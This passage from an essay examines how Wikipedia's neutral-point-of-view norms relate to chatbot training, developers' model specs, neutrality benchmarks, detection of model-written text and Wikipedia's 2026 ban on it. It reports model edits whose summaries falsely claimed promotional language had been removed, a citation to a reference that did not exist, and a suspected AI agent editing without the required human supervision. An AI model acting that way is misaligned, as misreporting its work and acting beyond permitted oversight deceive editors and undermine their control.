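The paper's own figures are less clear-cut. With one of the collections, the probability of a supportive answer rose by between 0.01 and 0.27 on abortion, immigration and climate change. The largest increase is not far below the 0.38 from WildChat. The probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.05 to 0.24 with every method on all three topics. Ordinary preference training may therefore remove some of the neutrality that fine-tuning added.

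Preference training usually has little effect on the positions a model takes. The better and worse answers in a standard pair tend to take the same position and differ in length, tone or style.

To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it, and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Marking the supportive answers as better raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53. Marking the opposing answers as better moved the model only partway toward opposing it, because DPO works best on answers that the model was already fairly likely to give.

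Another method, PPO, left the model almost exactly where it was, whichever answers the researchers preferred. PPO uses a reward model, a program that scores answers, and tries to maximise roughly this:

average reward − β × distance from the fine-tuned model

The distance measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving them. With a large β, the model stays close to what fine-tuning taught it. A developer can change a model's opinions at this stage, but only with pairs whose answers disagree and a method that allows the change.

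### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with a statement, which shows the side a model takes when it has to choose. Bhatia and colleagues let models write freely to see whether they take a side at all. A model could lean towards open immigration after pretraining, learn from WildChat to avoid the subject, and still agree with a pro-immigration statement when the question allows only two answers. Pretraining would then explain which way its opinions lean, while fine-tuning would explain how openly it expresses them.

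The evidence fits that reading but doesn't prove it. Olmo 3's opinions leaned the same way at every stage and differed only in strength. However, its fine-tuning data leaned in the same direction as its pretraining data, and more heavily, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuned model kept its old opinions or learned them again. Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining, so they can't settle this either.

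The Chinese state-media experiment by Waight and colleagues is better evidence that opinions can survive assistant training, because the scripted news still affected the model's answers afterward. But that training was in English and had nothing to do with Chinese politics, so training specifically for neutral answers about China might have removed much of the effect.

### Newer attempts to separate the stages

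Work from 2026 mostly finds that post-training has a large effect on the answers users see. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in seven open-weight model families. For six of the seven developers, post-training moved the model's geopolitical preferences towards the developer's country or region. The base models were often much more neutral.

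Some of that apparent neutrality could be noise. Base models follow instructions badly, and Ceron and colleagues found only a weak signal in the models' opinions. If a model picks a country at random each time, its answers will be neutral on average. But random answers can't explain why the post-trained models favoured their home countries, so the main finding stands. That finding is also consistent with the state-media experiment, which showed what a large amount of slanted text can do, but not what normally has the greatest effect.

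*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked a wider measure of bias through every stage of training. The proportion of bias was 17.8% in the pretrained model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The paper classes 9.8 points of the original 17.8 as deep bias, which hardly changed afterwards. Nearly all the growth was in what it calls shallow bias. If the deep part stayed at exactly 9.8 points, it made up about a fifth of the bias in the finished model.

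These figures support Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning matters a lot, but not their finding that the later stages add little, since DPO alone added more than ten points. The two studies measure different things on different training data, so the effect of preference optimization probably depends on which answers the developer rewards.

Preference optimization can also bring back attitudes from pretraining. Developers usually build the reward model, which scores the assistant's answers, from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces reward models' value biases to that origin. Pretraining can therefore influence the assistant through both the model being trained and the reward model. The penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the first influence, but weakening that penalty doesn't reduce the second.

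An assistant that gives neutral answers may still have its old associations. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) examined Llama 3.1, which Meta had post-trained with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model's answers had become neutral, but its internal numbers still differed between the two American parties. Changing those numbers along the partisan direction also changed the answers, though not always as predicted.

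Research on race and gender shows a similar pattern. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews studies in which post-trained models show little prejudice when a text states somebody's race, but a good deal when the text only hints at it through African American English. The effect was strongest in models fine-tuned with human feedback. Another study in the review found that extra preference optimization reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Post-training seems to work best on the kinds of questions that appear explicitly in its examples.

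If Wikipedia's influence follows the same pattern, coverage should survive best of the three things a model could inherit. Post-training contains comparatively little text, so it is unlikely to teach a model about the weir upstream of the Hesk Dam if pretraining left the weir out. Framing should survive on subjects that developers ignore, such as minor politicians, and should change on abortion or immigration, where developers train for a particular kind of answer. The rules of evidence are harder to predict, because none of these studies measured how models judge sources. These are my guesses from evidence about other biases, since none of the studies compared models trained with and without Wikipedia.

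### The neutrality that developers ask for

Developers also write down how their models should handle disputed questions and train them accordingly. OpenAI's guidance is in its public Model Spec, and Anthropic's is in a long document it calls Claude's constitution. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules for action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. He considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

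Both companies' rules have much in common with NPOV. Most of the differences arise because a chatbot has a user and an encyclopedia article doesn't.

Under NPOV, an article may never give a verdict on a disputed question in its own voice. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear. Under Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. A user can ask a chatbot again which side is right, but a Wikipedia article gives only the sources' views.

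The constitution tells Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, which is close to NPOV's guidance on wording. OpenAI has both added and removed rules in this area. In October it retired most of the Spec's detailed style guidance, although Mowshowitz objects that some of that guidance, such as an instruction to love humanity, was about values rather than style.

Due weight has the closest parallel. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructed the model to describe significant views fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources, and to give each one attention according to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This nearly matches Wikipedia's NPOV policy, except that NPOV goes by a view's prominence in reliable sources and doesn't let editors weigh the evidence themselves. Anthropic's constitution also rejects false balance and calls for Claude to be plain about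 matters that the evidence has settled.

The resemblance suggests that Wikipedia's norms may reach chatbots through the people who write the developers' rules, who have presumably read a lot of Wikipedia, as well as through training on its articles. Studies of training data can't detect this indirect influence. But the similar wording is only weak evidence of borrowing, because good newspapers also describe significant views and attribute them.

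The rules of evidence have much less in common. Wikipedia requires a published source, while OpenAI's value of honesty, as Newsroom America summarizes it, requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. That rule allows the model to combine facts from several sources into a new conclusion, as long as it is honest about how certain the conclusion is. Developers want their models to reason, so when chatbots ignore Wikipedia's ban on original research, it may not be because post-training erased it.

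A chatbot's user can often suspend its neutrality, whereas Wikipedia's editors can't suspend NPOV even by agreement. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the early 2025 rule "Assume an objective point of view" as user-level, and users can still explicitly override user-level rules in the new Spec. A neighbouring rule required the model to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. So the woman from the valley could get a speech blaming the dam's operator if she asked for one, in language that no Wikipedia article could use. Anthropic likewise treats balance as a default that businesses using Claude can adjust, for example to build a tool for practising debates.

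OpenAI describes all this as an aim. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Constantin reports that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### How the companies test for it

Both companies have published tests of political even-handedness. OpenAI's, from 2025, has about 500 questions on subjects from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each subject comes in five political variations, including an emotionally provocative right-wing one, according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The test penalizes a model for presenting political opinions as its own, amplifying a user's emotional language, or covering only one side of a contested topic.

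Those three faults correspond well to NPOV. A Wikipedia entry with those faults would give a verdict, use loaded words and neglect due weight. But the same article points out that OpenAI never defines "bias", and argues that the test is mainly about how the model behaves towards its users. Wikipedia has no rule about echoing a reader's anger, because its editors don't know who will read an entry.

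Companies also have a commercial reason to do well on such tests, because their customers include the federal government. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered that AI systems the government buys should show "ideological neutrality". Wikipedia's volunteers developed NPOV because they needed to write articles together, not to satisfy customers.

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test gives a model two matching requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. If the model writes a full, persuasive essay for one side and a short, reluctant one for the other, it has treated the sides unequally. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) borrows the method to try to make models more even-handed, and uses the test's 60 subject categories and nine kinds of task to generate 3,240 new pairs.

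This test is a good way to find favouritism, and it doesn't require anyone to define a perfectly neutral answer. But it does not measure due weight. Suppose one user asks for the best case that the Hesk Dam destroyed the salmon and another asks for the best case that overfishing did. An even-handed chatbot should help both equally well, but a Wikipedia article should give more space to the dam explanation, because three published studies support it and only the dam's operator blames overfishing.

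If developers rewarded equal treatment on every subject, they would train models away from NPOV wherever the published evidence strongly favors one side. The damage should be small if they mainly test questions on which both sides have serious support, such as tax rates or gun laws. To choose those questions, someone has to decide which disputes are still open, which Wikipedia's editors also argue about on their talk pages.

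## Do models apply neutrality the way Wikipedia's editors do?

In tests so far, models do much better at sounding neutral than at matching Wikipedia editors' decisions about which sentences break the NPOV policy and how to fix them. A chatbot can usually quote the policy when asked, and its answers may sound neutral to most readers.

### Spotting biased edits

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran the most detailed test, posted in 2024 and published in 2026. They used the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Reid Pryzant and colleagues built by searching 423,823 Wikipedia revisions from 2004 to 2019. Each entry pairs a passage that an editor considered biased with the editor's neutral rewrite. The corpus covers only biased wording, such as loaded adjectives. It leaves out due weight, which nobody can judge without checking the sources.

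GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium each labelled 300 passages as biased or neutral. Half were originals and half were rewrites, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The researchers tried three sets of instructions: one without a definition of neutrality, one with five short NPOV principles, and one with principles specifically about wording. They tested each set with and without ten labelled examples on the same topic.

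Average accuracy was 58%. GPT-4 did best, scoring 63% when given the five principles and no examples. It reached 64% when the researchers added 20 examples with explanations that GPT-4 had written, but that test used only 90 passages, so the extra point could easily be due to chance. The choice of instructions made no significant difference for any model.

Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, although only half were. Examples lowered that figure to 59% but hardly helped the model tell biased passages from neutral ones, since accuracy rose only from about 54% to 56%. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 87% of the biased passages and 79% of the neutral ones without examples, and about 65% and 53% with them. Mistral-Medium called too many passages neutral, while GPT-4's errors were balanced.

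The models relied heavily on loaded words when judging bias. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and GPT-4 labelled the passage biased because "hypocrite" is an opinion. But the passage attributed that opinion to the advertisement, as NPOV requires. By GPT-4's standard, an article couldn't report that a named critic had called the Hesk Dam disastrous.

Models often missed bias in passages without such words. Editors had objected to one passage about a bill that "protects americans against discrimination" based on their genes, and to another about how far people can see across Lake Michigan on a clear day. A person would probably need to read the rest of the article, and perhaps its talk page, to see why editors objected.

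The low scores may therefore be partly due to flaws in the test. Each label comes from a single editor, and some of the rewrites are questionable. For example, one editor took a claim that a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions and made it stronger by changing "can treat" to "treats". A model could reasonably call the new version biased, but the corpus counts it as neutral.

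Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't test experienced Wikipedians on the same passages, so we don't know what a good score would be. In an earlier study, people correctly picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence only 37% of the time. The task was different, but the result suggests that ordinary readers would struggle too.

### Rewriting them

Models did better when they knew that a passage was biased and only had to fix it. GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased passages under four sets of instructions, and the researchers compared the words it removed with those that editors had removed:

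precision = words removed by both / words removed by the model

recall = words removed by both / words removed by the editor

One passage began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and went on, ungrammatically, "especially because they think out of date". The editor removed only "unfortunately". In one version, GPT-4 also removed it, but replaced "especially" with "possibly" and "they think" with "it is perceived as".

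The comparison ignores very common words such as "they", which leaves three words that GPT-4 removed: "unfortunately", "especially" and "think". The editor had removed one of those three, so precision is 1/3. Recall is 1/1 because GPT-4 removed the only counted word that the editor had removed.

Across all 800 rewrites, recall averaged 79% and precision 37%. The instructions changed the balance between them:

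| Instructions to GPT-4 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the passage | 37% | 77% |
| Rewrite it, changing as few words as possible | 47% | 67% |
| Criticise the passage, then rewrite it | 29% | 89% |
| Criticise it, then rewrite it, changing as few words as possible | 36% | 82% |

Excluding very common words, GPT-4 added about eight words per passage and removed about six, while editors added between one and two and removed between two and three.

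Some of GPT-4's extra changes were improvements. One version of the clinic passage said the clinic "claims to treat" conditions, which at least doesn't endorse the treatment, although Wikipedia's guidance warns against "claimed". Other changes made the text worse. In a caption that called Mathew Brady a "noted" photographer, GPT-4 replaced the word with a longer phrase about how widely recognised he was. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites by hand and found no invented facts, but they did find unnecessary hedges and needless attempts to present both sides.

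Replacing "especially because" with "possibly because" in the Java passage is a small change, but it makes the explanation less certain. Without a source, GPT-4 had no basis for deciding how certain the explanation should be.

Members of the public nevertheless preferred GPT-4's versions. In blind comparisons between an editor's rewrite and GPT-4's, 147 Americans chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time.

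These preferences may partly reflect grammar. The editor of the Java passage left "they think out of date" uncorrected, while GPT-4 fixed it, and a reader could easily mistake the smoother sentence for the more neutral one. The researchers suspect that such changes influenced the ratings. They had tidied capitalization and punctuation beforehand, but not grammar. They also didn't ask any group of Wikipedia editors to judge the pairs.

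### Newer models

The models in the study are old (its version of GPT-4 dates from January 2024), and nobody seems to have repeated the labelling test with current ones. The closest recent work, *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026), is on rewriting. It uses 107 complaints from Wikipedia's NPOV noticeboard, where editors bring disputes about neutrality. Each complaint concerned a single sentence, which a model then had to fix.

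The researchers had a model break the NPOV policy, which is about 15,000 words long, into more than a hundred separate rules. They then gave the model that did the rewriting no rules, all of them, or only those that a model had judged applicable to the sentence. These are the shares of complaints that each model resolved:

| Rules supplied | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
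| All | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the applicable ones | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Supplying the full policy made a large difference, whereas the short principles had hardly helped GPT-4 label passages. The full policy is much more detailed. The model was also told that somebody had objected to the sentence, so it didn't have to find problem sentences itself. Selecting only the applicable rules helped less. For DeepSeek-V4, the gain over using all the rules was five sentences.

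Both models were probably trained on Wikipedia's policies, but they often failed to apply them unless the prompt included the rules. Without the rules, Qwen3 seems to have left most sentences nearly unchanged, since it scored 4.94 out of 5 for preserving the original content.

DeepSeek-V4 fixed more sentences with the applicable rules, but its score for preserving content fell from 4.70 without rules to 4.13 with them. This resembles GPT-4's low precision, although the measure is different.

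The noticeboard cases are closer to real disputes than the older corpus is, but they don't show whether a model would reach the community's decision. Sun and colleagues selected specific complaints about one sentence, without requiring that other editors agree with them. A language model also did the scoring, though two people who checked 40 cases ranked the three main methods in the same order.

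*BAIT* (2026) tests newer models on a task more like labelling, but with news articles: finding wording that could trigger cognitive biases in a reader. Performance is measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. Six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.45 and 0.62 without examples and between 0.64 and 0.69 with ten. Scoring one human annotator's labels against another's gave 0.745.

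Recent models can come fairly close to human agreement on this kind of task if they see examples. They were much worse at identifying every kind of trigger in an article. None got the full set right for more than 13% of articles, while the two annotators agreed on it for 36%. Even people working from the same definitions often disagree about bias, and Wikipedia's editors, who come to an article with different views, probably disagree at least as often.

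Newer models still differ in how readily they call something biased, much as GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium did. When Vlahos and colleagues reworded their instructions, 86.25% of the models' neutrality ratings stayed the same, but the models disagreed widely with one another. An editor who asks a chatbot whether an article is neutral will therefore get an answer that depends a good deal on which chatbot they use.

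Training a model on editors' decisions may work better than describing the policy to it. Johnson and colleagues say that models fine-tuned on editors' NPOV changes have generally been good at judging tone in Wikipedia articles. They warn against using these models to compare Wikipedia with other publications, because the models may detect differences in style rather than bias.

People don't learn the norm easily from corrections either. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) reviews work by Pavalanathan and colleagues, who found that flagging an article as biased made its language less biased but did little to change how individual editors wrote. Wikipedia's neutrality depends on editors correcting each other, which a test of one model's first attempt doesn't measure.

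### Due weight

A model could remove every loaded word from an article and still give some views too much space. To test this, researchers would have to give a model a set of sources and compare the space each view gets in the model's article with its prominence in the sources. No published test seems to do this.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions. The participants had said whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. That could be a failure, but a proportionate summary would also give minority opinions less space. The test is based on the opinions of individual people, whereas Wikipedia's editors judge due weight from published sources.

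*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) departs further from Wikipedia's rule. It treats an answer as neutral if people on each side approve of it equally, and it includes a position if enough people hold it, however weak the arguments for it are. This gives smaller groups more than their proportional share. A popular belief that no serious publication defends could get as much consideration as the research against it, and Wikipedia's due weight rule doesn't allow that. A model could therefore do well on one standard and badly on the other.

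Leaving something out can also make an answer biased. *Editorial Alignment* (2026) describes workshops in which encyclopedia editors reviewed answers that a model had written from their encyclopedia's entries. An answer about a form of neurodivergence left out information that the editor thought was needed to avoid reinforcing prejudice. Counting the words that a model removes can't detect this kind of omission.

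### Choosing sources

The evidence on sources is mixed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes that models and people wrote to correct posts on the social network X. The models' sources were more often in the highest categories for credibility and factual reporting. Reuters, for example, appeared in 7.7% of the models' notes and 1.6% of the human ones.

This advantage is less certain than it looks, because the ratings covered at least one source in 67.6% of the models' notes but only 35.1% of people's. The models also cited Instagram, YouTube and X quite often, which makes sense for notes about viral posts, but Wikipedia's editors rank social media low as a source. Both groups cited Wikipedia in more than 7% of their notes, and editors don't accept Wikipedia as a source for its own articles.

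Models may also confuse a source's politics with its reliability. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets against fixed criteria. When the models erred, they tended to call right-leaning outlets unreliable and centrist or left-leaning ones reliable. Wikipedia's rules don't disqualify a source for bias, so an editor who relied on those ratings would exclude some acceptable outlets and admit some poor ones. The study used models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but newer ones may do better.

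Wikipedia editors describe worse problems. One editor interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that models sometimes gave no sources and sometimes cited "unreliable junk commercial websites". Chatbots have since become better at searching the web, so this complaint may be partly out of date.

### What editors notice in model-written prose

Volunteers who clean up model-written text have collected their observations in Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page with no official force. It includes many examples from real articles and drafts.

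A common sign of chatbot writing is that it inflates a subject's significance. An article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia described its founding in 1989 as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". If no source supports this, the phrase is an editor's opinion stated as fact, or a conclusion that breaks Wikipedia's ban on original research. Chatbots often add such comments to the end of a sentence with a word like "highlighting" or "reflecting".

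Another sign is a promotional tone, even when the user has asked for an encyclopedic one. Some edits added promotional language even though their edit summaries said it had been removed. The volunteers note that GPT-4 and other older models wrote more openly promotional text, while newer ones are more subtly positive and tend to avoid phrases such as "the best".

Models also attribute claims to unnamed experts or observers, or present the view of one or two sources as widely held. In the Hesk Dam article, "experts argue that overfishing is to blame" would hide that the only source for this view is the dam's operator, so readers couldn't judge how much weight to give it.

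More recently, volunteers have also seen the opposite problem, too much attribution. As of October 2026, they list emphasis on sources and media coverage among the most common signs of AI writing. In one of their invented examples, a chatbot writes that "sources identified" a man as "associated with leadership" of a company, instead of saying that he was its chief executive. This makes a plain fact look like an opinion, as "scientists believe that the Earth is round" does.

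Some drafts state that their subject has received "independent coverage", a phrase from the notability guideline. That guideline gives editors a test to apply, so a model that tells readers the subject passes it is repeating the rule's wording without serving its purpose. An article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide mentioned coverage by ABC News as proof of the restaurant's prominence, but the reference for that sentence didn't exist.

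These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The volunteers collected text that somebody had noticed, so a model-written paragraph that followed the rules well would probably not be on the page. People write promotional articles too, especially about their own companies. (How much of Wikipedia models now write is a separate question.)

### What researchers have measured

Measurements of model prose support some of these observations, though most of the measurements come from other kinds of writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment in which models continued 500-word passages by human authors. Post-trained models used present participle clauses, such as "highlighting its importance", two to five times as often as people did. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that the verb "underscore" was about 21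 times as frequent in scientific writing in the later of the two periods it compared.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models edited people's essays. Even when they were supposed to make minimal edits, they increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Fewer pronouns make an essay more impersonal and so more like an encyclopedia article. But Wikipedia's editors often remove adjectives to make a passage neutral, so the same edit can also move a text away from Wikipedia's style.

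All these figures are counts of words and grammatical forms, not of policy breaches. "Underscoring" is acceptable if a source supports the claim, and a sentence without any suspicious words can still break NPOV. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that studies comparing whole Wikipedia articles written by models and by people have reached different conclusions.

The style probably owes more to post-training than to the articles that models learned from. In the experiment with 500-word passages, Llama base models imitated human writing better than their post-trained versions. The cleanup volunteers suspect both stages, because text on the internet tends to praise famous people and developers then train chatbots to write what most people like. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this later training also helps explain why the public preferred GPT-4's rewrites. If so, training chatbots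 to please ordinary readers may make their prose less acceptable to Wikipedia's editors.

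## How much of Wikipedia do models already write, and what do its rules allow?

The best available estimate is that models wrote at least 4% of the articles created on English Wikipedia in August 2024, though their share of the whole encyclopedia is probably much smaller. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned model-written text from its articles, except for light copyediting and translation, but editors can enforce the ban only on text they recognise as model-written.

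### Counting new articles with detectors

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles from August 2024. One was GPTZero, a commercial product whose method is secret. The other, Binoculars, is open and compares two measurements from a pair of language models:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the article. Cross-perplexity measures how far the two models' predictions differ on the same text. An unusual subject tends to raise both numbers, so the score divides perplexity by cross-perplexity to partly cancel the subject's effect. A low score means the wording is suspiciously predictable.

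Brooks and colleagues had no articles that they knew models had written, so they couldn't measure how many such articles the detectors miss. To limit false alarms, they set each detector to flag about 1% of 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with models. Among the new articles, GPTZero flagged 156 (5.4%) and Binoculars flagged 96 (3.3%). They subtracted 1 percentage point for false alarms from GPTZero's figure to get their estimate of 4.4%. But by their counts, the detectors flagged 39 and 31 of the old articles, slightly more than 1%, so the estimate should perhaps be closer to 4%.

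Forty-five of the new articles were flagged by both detectors, and none of the old ones were, so those 45 very probably contain model-written text. The true share could be well above 4%, because both detectors miss some model-written text. Both flagged lower shares of new articles in German and French, but they are also less reliable outside English. In Italian, 57 of the articles that Binoculars flagged were one contributor's translations from the French Wikipedia.

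Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles and their histories and found eight that promoted a business or something similar. One claimed that notable people had lived on a British estate, and the moderator who deleted it pointed out that the house was for sale. Another eight pushed a political view. One user changed the result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and about an hour later created a model-written article on an uprising in the same place.

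Other articles had good citations and seemed to come from people who knew a narrow subject well, such as fungi or snakes. But on average, the articles that either detector flagged had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general.

### Measuring word use in existing articles

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* looks for changes in vocabulary across large groups of articles, rather than judging whether a model wrote each one, as detectors do. It covers eight subjects, including physics, art and sport, with about 31,000 to 55,000 articles in each, and uses the text as it stood on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025.

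Models overuse certain words, such as "crucial" and "additionally". To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini revise text from Wikipedia's Featured Articles, the ones that editors rate highest, in their versions from January 2022. For each word they calculated the relative change in its frequency:

r = (frequency after revision − frequency before) / frequency before

They took the word's average frequency in 2018–2020 as the frequency to expect without models. If a model had revised the share η of all the text, the word's frequency should have risen by about η × expected × r. The best estimate of η across many words is then:

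η = Σ [(observed − expected) × expected × r] / Σ (expected × r)²

Suppose "crucial" used to appear 100 times per million words, and revision by a model raises that by half, so r is 0.5. If a model had revised everything, the word would appear 150 times. If it appears 101 times, the increase is one-fiftieth of the possible 50, so η is 2%. With many words, η is the single share that best fits all of them, with more weight given to common words that models change a lot.

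Vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to models. The researchers therefore ran the formula on the years 2018 to 2022, when the true share was close to zero, and fitted a straight line to the results. They extended this line to 2023–2025 and subtracted it from the estimates for those years, which left about 1% in some subjects.

That figure is uncertain, because it varied with the choice of words and a small error in the trend line matters a lot when the whole effect is 1%. The method also can't tell whether a model wrote "crucial" or a person picked up the word from chatbots. Most other changes in style, but not all, were in the direction that models would push them. For example, GPT-4o mini and Gemini reduced passive verbs in the researchers' simulations, but Wikipedia's articles did not show the same trend.

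### New articles and the whole encyclopedia

The 4% and the 1% are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million articles and gains 30,000 in a year, of which models write 5%. That makes 1,500 articles, or about 0.15% of the total. At that rate, new articles alone could produce a 1% effect on the whole encyclopedia only if they made up a fifth of its articles. If the 1% is right, much of it must come from editors who used models to revise or extend older articles.

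Editors have since deleted several of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged, which widens the gap further. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from a moderator or a bot.

On the wider web, newer pages are also more likely to show signs of AI writing. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language pages it sampled in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

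The most recent figures for Wikipedia come from newcomers in Wiki Education's university programmes. The organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) reports that Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 178 of their 3,078 new articles since 2022, or 5.8%. A later post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), tracks all the text that students add. The flagged share peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after staff began emailing students whose text Pangram had flagged.

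Neither figure works as an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. Most of the students' flagged text was on practice pages and in drafts, not in articles. Unlike most new editors, the students also had training and staff who checked on them.

### Can detectors find model-written edits?

Editors usually need to check a new paragraph or a reworded sentence in an article that people wrote, and rarely an entire article generated from a single prompt. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on such edits in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Four models wrote opening paragraphs for sections, summarised articles, or rewrote biased passages neutrally. Half the test texts were written by humans, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

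Detectors trained on examples of the task averaged 78%, and detectors without such training averaged 58%. These are the English results for one detector of each kind:

| Editing task | Binoculars, not trained on the task | XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an article | 61% | 91% |
| Write a section's opening paragraph | 59% | 83% |
| Neutralise a paragraph | 56% | 76% |
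| Neutralise a sentence | 52% | 61% |

Binoculars, one of the two detectors behind the estimate for August 2024, did little better than chance here, although it had less text to work with than a whole article provides. The results suggest that the 4% estimate misses a good deal of text that people and models wrote together.

Sentences that a model had rewritten for neutrality were the hardest to detect, because most of the words were still the original author's. These edits also affect framing most directly. GPT-4's neutral rewrites tended to change more than editors would have, so undetected rewriting could slowly add hedges or remove detail across many articles.

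A detector with 78% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the articles it flags. Suppose models wrote 50 of 1,000 new articles, and the detector judges 78% of each kind correctly. It will flag 39 model-written articles and 209 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags will be false. Brooks and colleagues avoided this by setting a strict threshold, but a stricter detector misses more model-written articles.

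The longer follow-up, *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 detectors and six models. Detectors trained on the task were up to 10% less accurate on realistic edits than on articles generated from a simple prompt, and untrained detectors were up to 32% less accurate. Detectors trained on realistic edits also worked on the simple articles, but the reverse was not true. The paper concludes that most detectors are too unreliable for automatic use on sites like Wikipedia.

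Both studies used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *WETBench* also left out translation, and it acknowledges having no evidence that editors use models in exactly the ways it tested.

### From a failed proposal to a ban

English Wikipedia's editors began drafting rules on language models in 2023. One proposed policy would have allowed model-written text if the editor checked it by hand and disclosed which model had produced it, but not enough editors agreed. In August 2025, editors settled for a faster way to delete the most obvious cases of model-written text.

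Under a short guideline that followed on 24 November 2025, models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An editor could still paste a model-written section into an existing article, or write two sentences by hand and have a chatbot expand them. Many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

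The German edition acted first. In February 2026, almost two-thirds of voters approved a ban on articles generated with language models, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports. Its editors may still use AI to translate, find errors and do research.

In early March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist created several articles and edited other pages on the English Wikipedia. AI agents carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Editors blocked the account, which they already had grounds to do because Wikipedia has long required approval and human supervision for bots. But the case added to the pressure for a stronger rule. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

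Editors adopted the guideline on 20 March, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. 404 Media put the vote at 40 to 2, and Information Age, the magazine of Australia's computing society, repeats that count. Adair mentions overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. The slight difference between these counts hardly matters, since Wikipedia's consensus policy gives more weight to arguments than to vote counts. Still, a few dozen people set a rule for an encyclopedia with a vast number of editors.

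Lebleu said an earlier guideline had seemed unlikely to last because editors had been divided on the issue. But the mood changed, Lebleu told 404 Media, "with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

### What the English rule allows

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans editors from using a model "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions.

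One exception is for copyediting. In the version of 22 March, editors could ask a model for "refinements to their own writing" and accept some of them after review, as long as the model added no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the wording a week after the decision as "basic copyedits". That is narrower, because "refinements" could include redrafting a clumsy paragraph.

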